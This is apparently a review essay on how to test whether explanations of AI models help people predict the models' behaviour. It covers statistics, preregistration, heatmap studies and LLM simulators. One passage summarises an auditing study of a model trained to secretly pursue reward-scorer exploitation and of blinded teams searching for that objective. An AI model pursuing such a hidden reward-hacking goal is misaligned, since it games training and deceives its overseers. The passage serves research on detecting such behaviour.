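According to the ITU, 20 listeners are often enough in a tightly controlled listening test. The right number depends on how much scores vary and how small a difference the experimenter wants to detect. People vary much more in how well they predict a model than trained listeners do in how they hear a codec, so tests of explanations usually need larger groups.

For two separate groups, the smallest difference that a study can reliably detect is roughly

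2.49 × √(SD₁² / n₁ + SD₂² / n₂)

where SD is the standard deviation of the scores in each group and n is the number of people. The 2.49 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true difference is this large. It applies to a one-tailed test at the 0.05 level, which looks for a difference in only one direction.

Before their study, Baer and colleagues assumed that scores would spread evenly between 35% and 95%, which implies a standard deviation of 17.3 points. With 50 people per group, they could expect to detect a difference of 2.49 × √(17.3² / 50 + 17.3² / 50) = 8.6 points.

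The scores varied more than expected. The standard deviation was 23.7 points with fully correct heatmaps and 17.9 with 85% correct ones. With 51 people per group, the smallest detectable difference was about 10.3 points. The observed difference was 6.6 points, so it isn't surprising that the comparison was inconclusive. The table shows how many people per group a new study would need if its scores varied as much as these did.

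| True difference | One-tailed test | Two-tailed test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 55 | 70 |
| 6.6 points | 125 | 160 |
| 5 points | 220 | 275 |
| 3 points | 605 | 770 |

Halving the difference a study aims to detect quadruples the number of people it needs. Many of the uplifts in Hase and Bansal's study were below 5 points, so a study comparing separate groups would need several hundred people per condition to confirm effects of that size. A within-participants design needs fewer people.

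Researchers should plan the next study around the smallest difference that would matter to whoever uses the explanation, and run a small pilot study to find out how much scores vary. Planning around the 6.6 points found in the last study would be a mistake, because the true difference could be much smaller, or zero.

Giving each person more questions can also help, but only when luck causes much of the variation in scores. Someone who guesses on 20 yes/no questions will score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points. The group with the worst heatmaps had a standard deviation of 12.5 points, so most of its variation could be luck, and more questions would have reduced it. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, luck can explain less than a fifth of the variance. The rest comes from real differences between people, which only a larger group can average out.

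### How to show that a difference is small

A non-significant result doesn't show that two conditions are equally good, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference. ITU accepts a negative result as evidence against an effect of a given size if the experimenters chose their sample size in advance to detect that effect. If they didn't, ITU offers the rough substitute of checking whether the p-value is above 0.2 instead of 0.05. This is a weak safeguard, because a very small test will often produce a p-value above 0.2 even when the conditions differ.

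A non-inferiority test is better. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest loss that would be acceptable, and then tests whether the data rule out a loss that large. Baer and colleagues chose 10 percentage points, or two extra mistakes in 20 questions. The test statistic is

t = (margin − observed loss) / standard error

When heatmap correctness fell from 70% to 55%, accuracy fell by 1.9 points with a standard error of 2.6, so t = (10 − 1.9) / 2.6 = 3.1. This is well above the usual cutoff of about 1.66 for groups of this size, so a loss of 10 points or more is very unlikely. When correctness fell from 100% to 85%, accuracy fell by 6.6 points with a standard error of 4.2, so t = (10 − 6.6) / 4.2 = 0.8, which is too low to rule out a loss of 10 points or more.

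Baer and colleagues ran this test alongside an ordinary test for a loss, which gives four possible verdicts:

| Significant loss? | Loss of 10 points ruled out? | Verdict | Heatmap comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Meaningful reduction | 100% and 70%, 100% and 55%, 85% and 70% |
| Yes | Yes | Small but detectable | None |
| No | Yes | No meaningful difference | 70% and 55% |
| No | No | Inconclusive | 100% and 85% |

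The name of the first verdict is a little too strong, and "a loss that may be meaningful" would be more accurate. Accuracy fell by 8.1 points from the 85% group to the 70% group, with a confidence interval from 1.9 to 14.2. There was very probably some loss, but the best estimate is below the margin that the researchers considered meaningful.

The same method can show that a short explanation informs people nearly as well as a long one, or that a heatmap gives no useful uplift. For the heatmap, the researcher would have to rule out an uplift above, say, 5 points. In both cases, the researcher has to set the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards they can always find one that gives the verdict they want.

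### Preregistration

Researchers can adjust margins and many other choices after seeing the data, often without realising that they are favouring a particular result. In a preregistration, they record these choices in a dated public registry before collecting data. Baer and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses, sample size, main outcome, exclusion rules and analysis plan. They described their other findings, such as how participants explained the AI's pattern, as exploratory, so readers know to treat them as ideas for further testing. They also published their data and analysis scripts.

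The ITU strongly advises experimenters to specify their statistical model while designing the test, but doesn't ask them to publish it in advance. It also allows one-tailed tests when the experimenters predicted the direction of the difference. Readers can't check that the prediction came before the results unless there is a dated record of it.

The audio standards BS.1116 and MUSHRA both let experimenters analyse results as they come in and stop recruiting once they reach statistical significance. This advice conflicts with good practice because each extra check adds to the risk of a false positive. If researchers check their results at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first p-value below 0.05, the overall risk is about 14%. Researchers can still stop early if they preregister when they will check and use a stricter threshold. With five checks, a threshold of about 0.016 each time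 keeps the overall risk at 5%.

### Getting more from each answer

Large samples are expensive, so it helps to choose items that provide a lot of information. *Beyond Top Activations* did this for short descriptions of what neurons in image models respond to.

Researchers usually test such a description by showing people the images that activate the neuron most strongly and asking whether the description fits. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) explain in the first version of their paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, that this method ignores weaker activations and doesn't test whether other images that fit the description also activate the neuron. If a neuron responds only to Dalmatians, for example, the description "dogs" would fit all its top images, but anyone who relied on it would wrongly expect the neuron to respond to poodles.

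The researchers instead measured the correlation, across 50,000 images, between how strongly an image activates the neuron and whether it contains the thing described. Paying people to label every image would cost about $600 per description. A small random sample is cheaper but usually useless. If one image in 1,000 shows a Dalmatian, a random sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing none.

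They solved this with importance sampling. The researchers used SigLIP, an image model that estimates how well a phrase matches a picture, to predict which images contained the thing described. They then mostly drew images that were likely to affect the correlation, and drew the rest at random in case SigLIP was wrong. To keep the result unbiased, they gave less weight to images whose chance of selection they had raised. An image with ten times its normal chance of selection counted a tenth as much. This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

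The other problem was mistakes by the raters. Crowd workers on MTurk gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time, so for a rare object most of the "yes" answers would be wrong. The researchers combined the answers with Bayes' rule, which takes into account how likely the object was to be there in the first place. Suppose that chance is 5%, and two of three raters say yes. A majority vote would count the object as present, but:

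- odds before the ratings: 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053
- each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.77 / 0.23 = 3.35, and each "no" divides them by 3.35
- odds after two "yes" answers and one "no": 0.053 × 3.35 = 0.18, or a probability of 15%

Even three "yes" answers would raise the probability to only 66%. The starting chance can be the same for every image, or SigLIP can estimate it for each one. Combining answers this way cut the number of ratings per image by a factor of about three. Together, the two techniques cut the cost of the study by a factor of about 40, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160 for 1,000 descriptions.

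The descriptions were poor. Even the best of the five methods, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of only about 0.2. Its lead is also in some doubt. According to the paper's supplement, it was significantly ahead of the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, in both image models when SigLIP supplied the starting chances, but in neither when every image had the same starting chance. The tested version of Linear Explanations had used SigLIP to write its descriptions, so SigLIP's starting chances may have favoured it. Starting chances from SigLIP's successor, SigLIP 2, gave similar results, but the two models may well share the same biases.

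Importance sampling would let researchers testing uplift include many critical items without exaggerating how often they occur. Suppose a model behaves surprisingly on 5% of inputs, and an explanation has an uplift of 20 points on those and 2 points on the rest. If half the test items are surprising, the plain average is 11 points. Weighting the items by how common they are gives 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.9 points. The uplift on surprising items and the weighted average are both worth reporting, since the explanation helps a lot when the model is surprising but only a little in everyday use.

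Combining answers with Bayes' rule would be a mistake in such a test. When people predict a model's output, their errors show what the explanation failed to teach them, so correcting those errors would remove what the test is meant to measure. Correction suits image labelling, where errors are noise that hides a fact about the image.

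## What have controlled tests with people found?

In controlled tests, explanations have raised people's accuracy at predicting what a model will do by between 0 and about 40 percentage points. Most of the large experiments date from before 2025 and used image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about today's language models. They are still the clearest evidence on when explanations inform people, because newer studies of language models have been smaller and used fewer safeguards.

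### Choosing between two images

Since 2009, researchers have generated synthetic images to show what parts of an image classifier respond to. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to test whether such images help people predict responses inside a model. It studied units of an older classifier, Inception V1. A unit here is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image.

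The test resembled a BS.1116 trial. Participants saw two photographs in the middle of the screen and had to pick the one that activated the unit strongly. The other barely activated it. On either side were up to nine reference images that activated the unit strongly and up to nine that did not. Because participants had to choose, someone with no information would score 50%.

Ten people took the main test in a laboratory. They scored close to 50% without reference images and 82% with synthetic ones, so the synthetic images clearly informed them. But they scored 92% with ordinary photographs, and also answered 3.7 seconds faster and were more confident. The researchers had included the photographs only as a baseline.

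A second experiment with 23 people gave similar results, 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. People familiar with this kind of model did no better than lay people. Units that earlier authors had picked as good examples were only slightly easier than randomly chosen ones. With so few participants, neither comparison can rule out a modest difference.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage as references because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a model treats real images. In this test, synthetic images were also no better than photographs at isolating what a unit responds to, contrary to their supporters' claims.

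A more serious limitation is that participants could succeed by matching pictures that looked alike, without working out what the unit detects. The researchers say they were often surprised that people had found the right image. The test photographs also came from the extremes of each unit's range, which made the choice as easy as possible.

### What happens when part of the image is covered?

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, the same group (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) made the task harder. They reasoned that a person who knows what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict how the response changes when part of an image is covered. Photographs can mislead because features occur together. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, the photographs that activate it most strongly will show whole dogs, and a viewer can't tell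 whether the eyes or the faces matter. Synthetic images are supposed to solve this problem.

The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. In one copy, the square lay where it reduced the unit's response most, and in the other, where it reduced the response least. Participants chose the copy that they thought still activated the unit more. The researchers recruited crowd workers on MTurk and kept data from 50 people in each of five groups.

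| Reference images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% to 67% |

All four kinds of reference image helped significantly compared with none, but no kind was better than another. The researchers also calculated that always choosing the copy in which the main object was least covered would score 63%, without using any information about the unit. People who saw reference images scored only about 4 points higher.

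The experiment had more safeguards than most. The researchers fixed five exclusion rules before collecting data, mixed three obvious questions in with the 18 real ones, and repeated their laboratory finding online to check that crowd workers gave similar results. Two of the researchers took the whole test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

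However, only people who saw reference images had to answer every question in a practice round correctly before they could continue, because the questions had no obvious right answer without the references. This difference in screening may have removed weak participants from only four of the groups and so inflated the uplift.

It is also unclear how high people could have scored. The blurred photographs came closest to a high anchor, because they showed people which patch mattered most, yet they helped no more than the others. Perhaps the patch was hard to interpret even when people knew where it was. Testing a group told in words what the unit detects would have helped settle this, although nobody knows what many units detect.

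### Do newer models make it easier?

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the easier task again, on nine image models. They expected larger models, or models trained on more images, might have units that people find easier to understand. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 randomly chosen units.

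None of the newer models was easier to understand than the oldest, which the earlier experiments had used. People scored around 80% for all nine models when the references were photographs, and lower for every model when they were synthetic images.

The researchers then made the questions slightly harder for two of the models by replacing the photographs that activated a unit most and least with photographs from about the top and bottom 1% of its range. Accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to 50%, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. People had learned to recognise a unit's most extreme responses, but this helped them little with more ordinary ones. How easy a unit was at the extremes did not reliably predict whether it stayed easy on the harder questions.

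The random choice of units makes the result more general than one based on selected examples. However, the researchers rejected about 43% of the answers, mostly because people failed quality checks such as the practice questions. If more people failed practice when they had synthetic images, those who remained were better than average, and the true gap between synthetic images and photographs is larger than reported. The study had no group without reference images, so the baseline is guessing.

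Researchers have continued to improve synthetic images, but they have sometimes dropped the prediction task. For example, Zhou and colleagues' 2026 comparison of three newer methods did not include a prediction task.

### Three tests of the same heatmaps

Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), used one design to test heatmaps on three different problems, which makes it possible to see how much depends on the problem:

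- **Huskies and wolves.** The classifier had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- **Leaves.** The classifier told apart two plant families whose leaves have similar shapes, so people had to notice details such as veins and edges.
- **Foxes.** The classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and people had to work out why.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new images. They saw heatmaps only while studying, so they could not read the test answers off the heatmaps, but they could look back at the examples during the test. For the huskies and foxes, the classifier was wrong on half of the images, so recognizing the animal did not help participants predict its answer.

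The study had 1,150 participants. For each problem, about 30 people saw each of six kinds of heatmap, 30 saw none, and 30 saw a placebo. The placebo marked the parts of a picture that naturally catch the eye and contained no information about the classifier. The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
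| Placebo | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Three methods helped significantly with the huskies (Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad) and three with the leaves (Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients). None helped with the foxes. Grad-CAM was the best method for huskies and had the lowest score of all for foxes.

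The placebo group did slightly worse on two problems and slightly better on the third, which is weak evidence for Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The more useful finding is that the placebo did not help much on any problem, so the gains for huskies did not come from people looking more closely at the pictures.

The negative result for foxes is not conclusive either. Luck alone gives a score on 21 yes/no questions a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so even at best, a comparison between two groups of 30 could miss a benefit smaller than 7 points. But a substantial benefit is unlikely, because the groups shown heatmaps from five of the six methods scored below the group without heatmaps, and the sixth was level with it.

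The researchers found that neither faithfulness scores nor the complexity of the heatmaps explained why the heatmaps failed. Methods that scored well for faithfulness were, if anything, less useful to people. The researchers did find a difference in how similar the highlighted areas looked in the two classes. A heatmap shows which areas of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features of those areas mattered. If it marks the snow behind a wolf, the viewer understands at once. If it marks the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know whether their length, shape or colour decided the answer. Many of Baer and colleagues' participants had the same difficulty with peaks and valleys.

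This explanation is plausible, but the researchers reached it by comparing only three problems, which also differed in other ways. A stronger test would use one problem and vary how similar the two classes look.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran an online experiment comparing people who saw heatmaps with people who didn't. The heatmaps helped people notice some features the classifier was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 crowd workers looked at heatmaps from models for which the researchers knew roughly which of two concepts mattered more. The workers identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as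 when right.

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of experiments with heatmaps, reports that other kinds of explanation usually did better than heatmaps in direct comparisons. It also found that heatmaps designed for a particular application outperformed standard ones. Most of the experiments compared showing heatmaps with showing no explanation, and few used a placebo.

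In 2025, Kares, Speith and colleagues showed each of 166 people one of three kinds of heatmap and judged the heatmaps in three ways, which gave different results. People trusted all three kinds about equally and were equally satisfied with them. Grad-CAM improved people's understanding of the model the most, but a method called Guided Backpropagation had the best computed scores.

### Do explanations help people spot a wrong answer?

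*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) compared heatmaps with explanations that match parts of a new image to similar parts of known images. The researchers ran 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each. Most of the studies used a classifier of bird species, because few people know enough about birds to answer without the explanation. The researchers also hid the species names.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree show matching parts of other birds.

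| Method | Believed the model when it was right | Believed the model when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every explanation method. The researchers conclude that explanations make people trust a model even when it is wrong. However, nobody judged the predictions without an explanation, and people may tend to assume that a computer is right even without one. The table does show that the explanations were poor at revealing mistakes. With Grad-CAM, people believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones.

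In a harder task, participants saw four possible species, each with the explanation the model would give for it, and chose the one they thought the model had predicted. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, they were right 69% of the time when the model's prediction was correct and 54% when it was wrong. Guessing would give 25%, so the heatmaps did convey something about the model's choice.

BagNet always predicts the class whose heatmap shows the strongest evidence, so participants only had to pick the reddest of four heatmaps to identify its prediction. They did so 50% of the time when the model was correct and 30% of the time when it was wrong. These results show that an explanation can contain the answer in a form that people can't read, which matters when checking for answer leakage.

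Kim and colleagues compared these results with guessing rather than with a control group, which is reasonable when the species are unnamed and the explanations are the only clue. A placebo would still have been useful, because heatmaps for a correct prediction may cover the bird more neatly, and people may prefer neat heatmaps whatever the model does.

Participants rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after seeing their results. Several wrote that they had done worse than expected, and none wrote that they had done better. Participants said they would give up a model with explanations only for one that was at least 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, with the higher figure for risky uses such as self-driving cars. They evidently valued the explanations more than their scores justified.

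### Simple models that people can see

Some researchers argue that it is better to use a simple model whose workings people can see than to explain a complicated one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this idea in randomised, preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants worked with models that estimated housing prices. The models gave the same predictions but differed in how many features they used and in whether participants could see how each model combined its features.

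People predicted a model's output best when the model used few features and they could see its workings, so by the standard of forward simulation, they were informed. But they were no better at following the model when it was right, and those who could see its workings were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake. The researchers suspect that these people had too much information to take in.

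These results are compatible. A person can predict a model's output just by applying its rule, but to notice a mistake they also have to see that a particular home is unusual in a way the rule doesn't account for, and a screen full of numbers may distract them from that. In Buçinca and colleagues' later experiments with meals, a prediction task and a decision task also led to different conclusions.

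*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) examined how far such findings apply to a different task. The researchers showed 796 crowd workers explanations of two models that estimated the prices of Airbnb listings in New York. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings, so the first was more accurate. Participants had to say which model was more accurate. The explanations were bar charts of the features that mattered most. For the placebo, the researchers used random numbers for the bars.

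| Source of the bar chart | Data with 19 features | Data with 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression, a simple model | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression, a simple model | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP, a method for explaining complex models | 52.6% | 69.5% |

The placebo group's score of 60.2% seems surprisingly high, since the random numbers it saw couldn't have helped. The researchers think that people who found nothing useful in the bars picked the model with the smaller error on the listing shown. This went against the instructions, but it would have given the right answer for six of the ten listings in one version of the data and five of the ten in the other, close to the placebo group's scores.

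SHAP's improvement was 19.5 points over guessing but 9.3 points over the placebo, so a test without a placebo could have overstated its benefit. The simple models had no consistent advantage. Ridge regression had the highest score on one version of the data and the lowest on the other, where it did worse than random numbers. Dinu and colleagues also found no evidence that showing fewer features helped.

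This task measures whether people can tell a good model from a bad one. The results suggest that being able to predict what a model will do may not help people judge whether it is accurate. They don't refute the finding that people can predict simple models more easily, because the task doesn't measure prediction.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain itself in ordinary sentences, which can describe what mattered as well as where it was. This avoids the main weakness of a heatmap, but the explanation may not be true of the model.

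In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, GPT-4 Turbo summarised news articles, gave medical suggestions, and explained how it had done each. Another run of the same model split each explanation into separate points and wrote new inputs to which the explanation should apply. Three student annotators per task then checked how many of the points appeared in the model's outputs for those inputs.

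| Task | When the model reasoned before answering | When it explained its answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81% | 89% |
| Medical suggestions | 51% | 59% |

The difference between the tasks is statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of explanation is not. The researchers suggest that summarising is a skill that a model can describe with general rules, such as including the key event and when it happened. Medical advice depends on facts, and a small change in the patient's symptoms can change it completely. Someone who has read that the model recommends a nasal spray and a bacterial test for one patient can't assume that it will recommend both for the next patient.

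The figures show how consistently the model followed its explanations, but they don't measure uplift. The annotators could see the outputs they were checking, so they did not predict anything. There was also no comparison without explanations. Almost any news summary mentions the key event, and most readers would expect this without an explanation. The medical results have a further problem, because the annotators found that the model had split only 57% of the explanations correctly.

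Hong and Roth asked 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often, to make predictions with and without explanations. Explanations improved the predictions by only two points overall, but the effect varied with the kind of follow-up question. There were 100 questions of each kind.

| How the researchers made the follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
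| GPT-3.5 wrote it | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 wrote it | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 wrote it | 58% | 58% |
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Replaced a key word | 76% | 80% |
| Changed a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Added relevant facts | 76% | 82% |

With the explanations, people gave about 15 more correct answers out of 700. The researchers describe the improvement as consistent, but accuracy fell for one kind of question and stayed the same for another. They report no significance test for the human results. A gain this small could be due to chance or to people answering each question a second time.

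When a new question reversed an assumption in the original, people predicted the model's answers less accurately than random guessing would, and the explanations barely corrected this. For example, if the original question asked whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan, the new one might ask what would happen if the sea were 4,000 metres deeper. Such changes are meant to make the model change its answer, and people probably predicted poorly because many expected it to repeat what it had said before.

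Participants also wrote down how they made each prediction. Explanations helped when they named a criterion that applied directly to the new question. For instance, one participant read about a programme that gives eligible pupils free or cheaper lunches, and used it to predict the model's answer about guaranteed school lunches. When the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned, the explanation gave participants no basis for a prediction.

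GPT-4 was several generations old when the study appeared, and newer models may explain themselves better or worse. Few researchers have run comparable tests with people since. Many use LLM simulators instead, although *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a simulator can bypass the explanation it is given.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Prediction tasks use short questions, but people who audit a language model before its release have days to investigate it and many tools. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such an audit would work. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting known flaws in the programs that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then looked for worrying behaviour and its causes without knowing the objective.

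The three teams that could examine the model's internals and its training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

The blinding was a strong safeguard, and the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted it. But the result depends on only four teams. If one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, such as less skill or worse luck, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with less access. Three successes out of three are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%.

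The experiment can't show how much explanations of the model's internals contributed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also questioned the model and searched its training data. To measure how much labelled features help, researchers would need more teams with the same access, and would have to give the labels to only half of them. As in any search for a planted fault, some of the models should have no hidden objective.

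### Why team accuracy is not a measure of understanding

Many experiments measure how well people make decisions with an AI system's help. The largest summary of this work is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which statistically combined the results of 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference.

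This doesn't show that explanations fail to inform people, because a team's accuracy is not a reliable measure of what the person knows about the AI system. Suppose the system is right in 90 of 100 cases and a person working alone is right in 70. If the person accepts all the AI's advice, the team gets 90 cases right, even if the person knows nothing about the system. Suppose a more cautious person checks the advice, sometimes overrules it wrongly, and gets 80 right. An explanation that persuades this person to stop checking raises the team's accuracy by 10 points without teaching them anything.

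A person's understanding of the system can also improve while the team's accuracy stays the same. The person may learn to predict everything the system will say and still not know which of its answers are wrong, because that requires knowledge of the subject, such as medicine or birds.

Team accuracy also depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task alone. In the same meta-analysis, combining people with AI improved results when the people were better and worsened them when the AI was better. Teams given the same explanation could therefore succeed in one experiment and fail in another.

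### Where explanations helped

The next table compares the prediction tests for which it is possible to calculate uplift.

| Test | Comparison without explanations | Placebo | Uplift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, photographs | Yes | No | About 40 |
| Borowski and colleagues, synthetic images | Yes | No | About 30 |
| Colin and colleagues, huskies and wolves | Yes | Yes | Up to 21 |
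| Colin and colleagues, leaves | Yes | Yes | Up to 10 |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered images | Yes | No | 6 to 7 |
| Hong and Roth | Yes, but always first | No | 2 |
| Colin and colleagues, foxes | Yes | Yes | None |

The husky and fox tests both had a control group, a placebo and hidden explanations. The best method in the husky test had an uplift of 21 points, but the fox test found no benefit. Weak safeguards therefore don't explain why only some of these tests found a benefit. Since the two tests had the same design, the difference must come mainly from the classifiers and what people had to learn about them.

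The choice of questions matters at least as much as the choice of explanation. Synthetic images seemed very informative when people had to tell a unit's strongest responses from its weakest, slightly informative when something covered part of the image, and nearly useless when the photographs produced slightly less extreme responses. A researcher who ran only the easiest test would have concluded that the images were very informative.

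In the successful cases, the explanation usually pointed to something that people could recognise at once but would not have guessed, such as the snow behind a wolf. Explanations helped little when people could already guess the answer, or when they still had to work out what the highlighted part meant. Written comments from Hong and Roth's volunteers show the same pattern, as the volunteers benefited when an explanation named a criterion they could apply directly. Hase and Bansal's results are harder to fit into this pattern because most of their uplifts were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

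This pattern comes from looking back at a handful of experiments, mostly with image classifiers, that differ in many ways, so it is a hypothesis that still needs testing. None of these experiments with language models combined a control group, a placebo and enough people to detect an uplift of a few points, so it is still unclear whether the explanations today's models give of themselves help people predict what the models will do.

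## Can language models stand in for human participants?

Studies with enough people to detect a small uplift are slow and expensive, so many researchers use an LLM simulator, a language model that makes the predictions in place of human participants. The procedure is otherwise the same. One model answers a question, and a second model predicts the first model's answer to a new question, both with and without seeing the explanation.

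The main attraction of using language models is scale. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), language models rated all 989 explanations that the researchers had generated with 18 prompts. The human study kept 216 participants but covered only 100 explanations, from five of the prompts.

### An early benchmark

In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) built a fully automated test of this kind, with yes/no questions on 12 topics related to AI safety, such as power seeking and harmful requests. They avoided questions with an objectively right answer, because a simulator could predict a competent model's answers to those without learning anything about the model. The test questions also contained phrases that did not appear in the examples, so copying the answer from a similar example would often fail.

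The simulator, GPT-4, predicted how likely two small language models were to answer yes. For each test question it saw ten similar questions with the model's answers, and in four of the five conditions it also saw an explanation of each answer. It never saw an explanation of the test question itself, which could have given away the answer. The score for each prediction was

y ln(y / p) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y) / (1 − p))

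where y is the model's probability of answering yes and p is GPT-4's prediction. A perfect prediction scores 0. If the model says yes 80% of the time and GPT-4 predicts 60%, the score is 0.09.

| Explanation (lower scores are better) | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The model's own written reasons | 0.10 | 0.10 |
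| Words that received the most attention inside the model | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Words picked out by Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Averaged over the topics, no method reliably beat the control. Mills and colleagues also ran a check that amounts to a high anchor. They replaced the language model being explained with a simple formula, and GPT-4's score improved from 0.54 without an explanation to 0.30 with a rough description of the formula and 0.16 with its exact weights. GPT-4 could therefore use a good explanation, at least of something this simple, so the four methods probably conveyed little. Both target models were small, so the result may not apply to today's models.

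### Predicting the effect of editing a prompt

The most thorough recent test comes from Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme. They wanted to explain things that models do in ordinary use, rather than faults that researchers had planted. Their system, CHIVE, finds such behaviour and investigates its causes in four steps:

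1. **Sample.** The target model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. About nine in ten prompts come from real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers, and writes a yes/no question that defines it.
3. **Investigate.** An AI agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways. After each edit, the target model answers another 30 times, and a separate model uses the yes/no question to count how often the behaviour still occurs.
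4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The researchers keep investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code. In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The parameter names "max" and "min" apparently caused the mistake, since it appeared in only 1 of 30 answers after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

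CHIVE turns the experiments into claims that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because the agent thought each was worth testing. The researchers removed claims that had vague causes, results they could not reproduce, or edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 of the 4,433 claims about Gemma.

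A run of this size costs about $3,300 in calls to Claude, or $1.90 per investigation. Others have already reused the system. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) applied it to a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, to produce training data.

To test interpretability tools, Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor, also a language model, the original conversation and one claim, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the target model's activations:

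- an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations
- a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in a passage of text
- a sparse autoencoder, which lists the active features with their labels

The predictors could not edit the prompt or the activations, because doing so would have been close to running the experiment. The next table shows the probability that a predictor rated a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 0.5.

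| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle as well | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural language autoencoder as well | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder as well | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, both with and without written reasoning, and for the full, unfiltered set of claims about Gemma. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings, without success.

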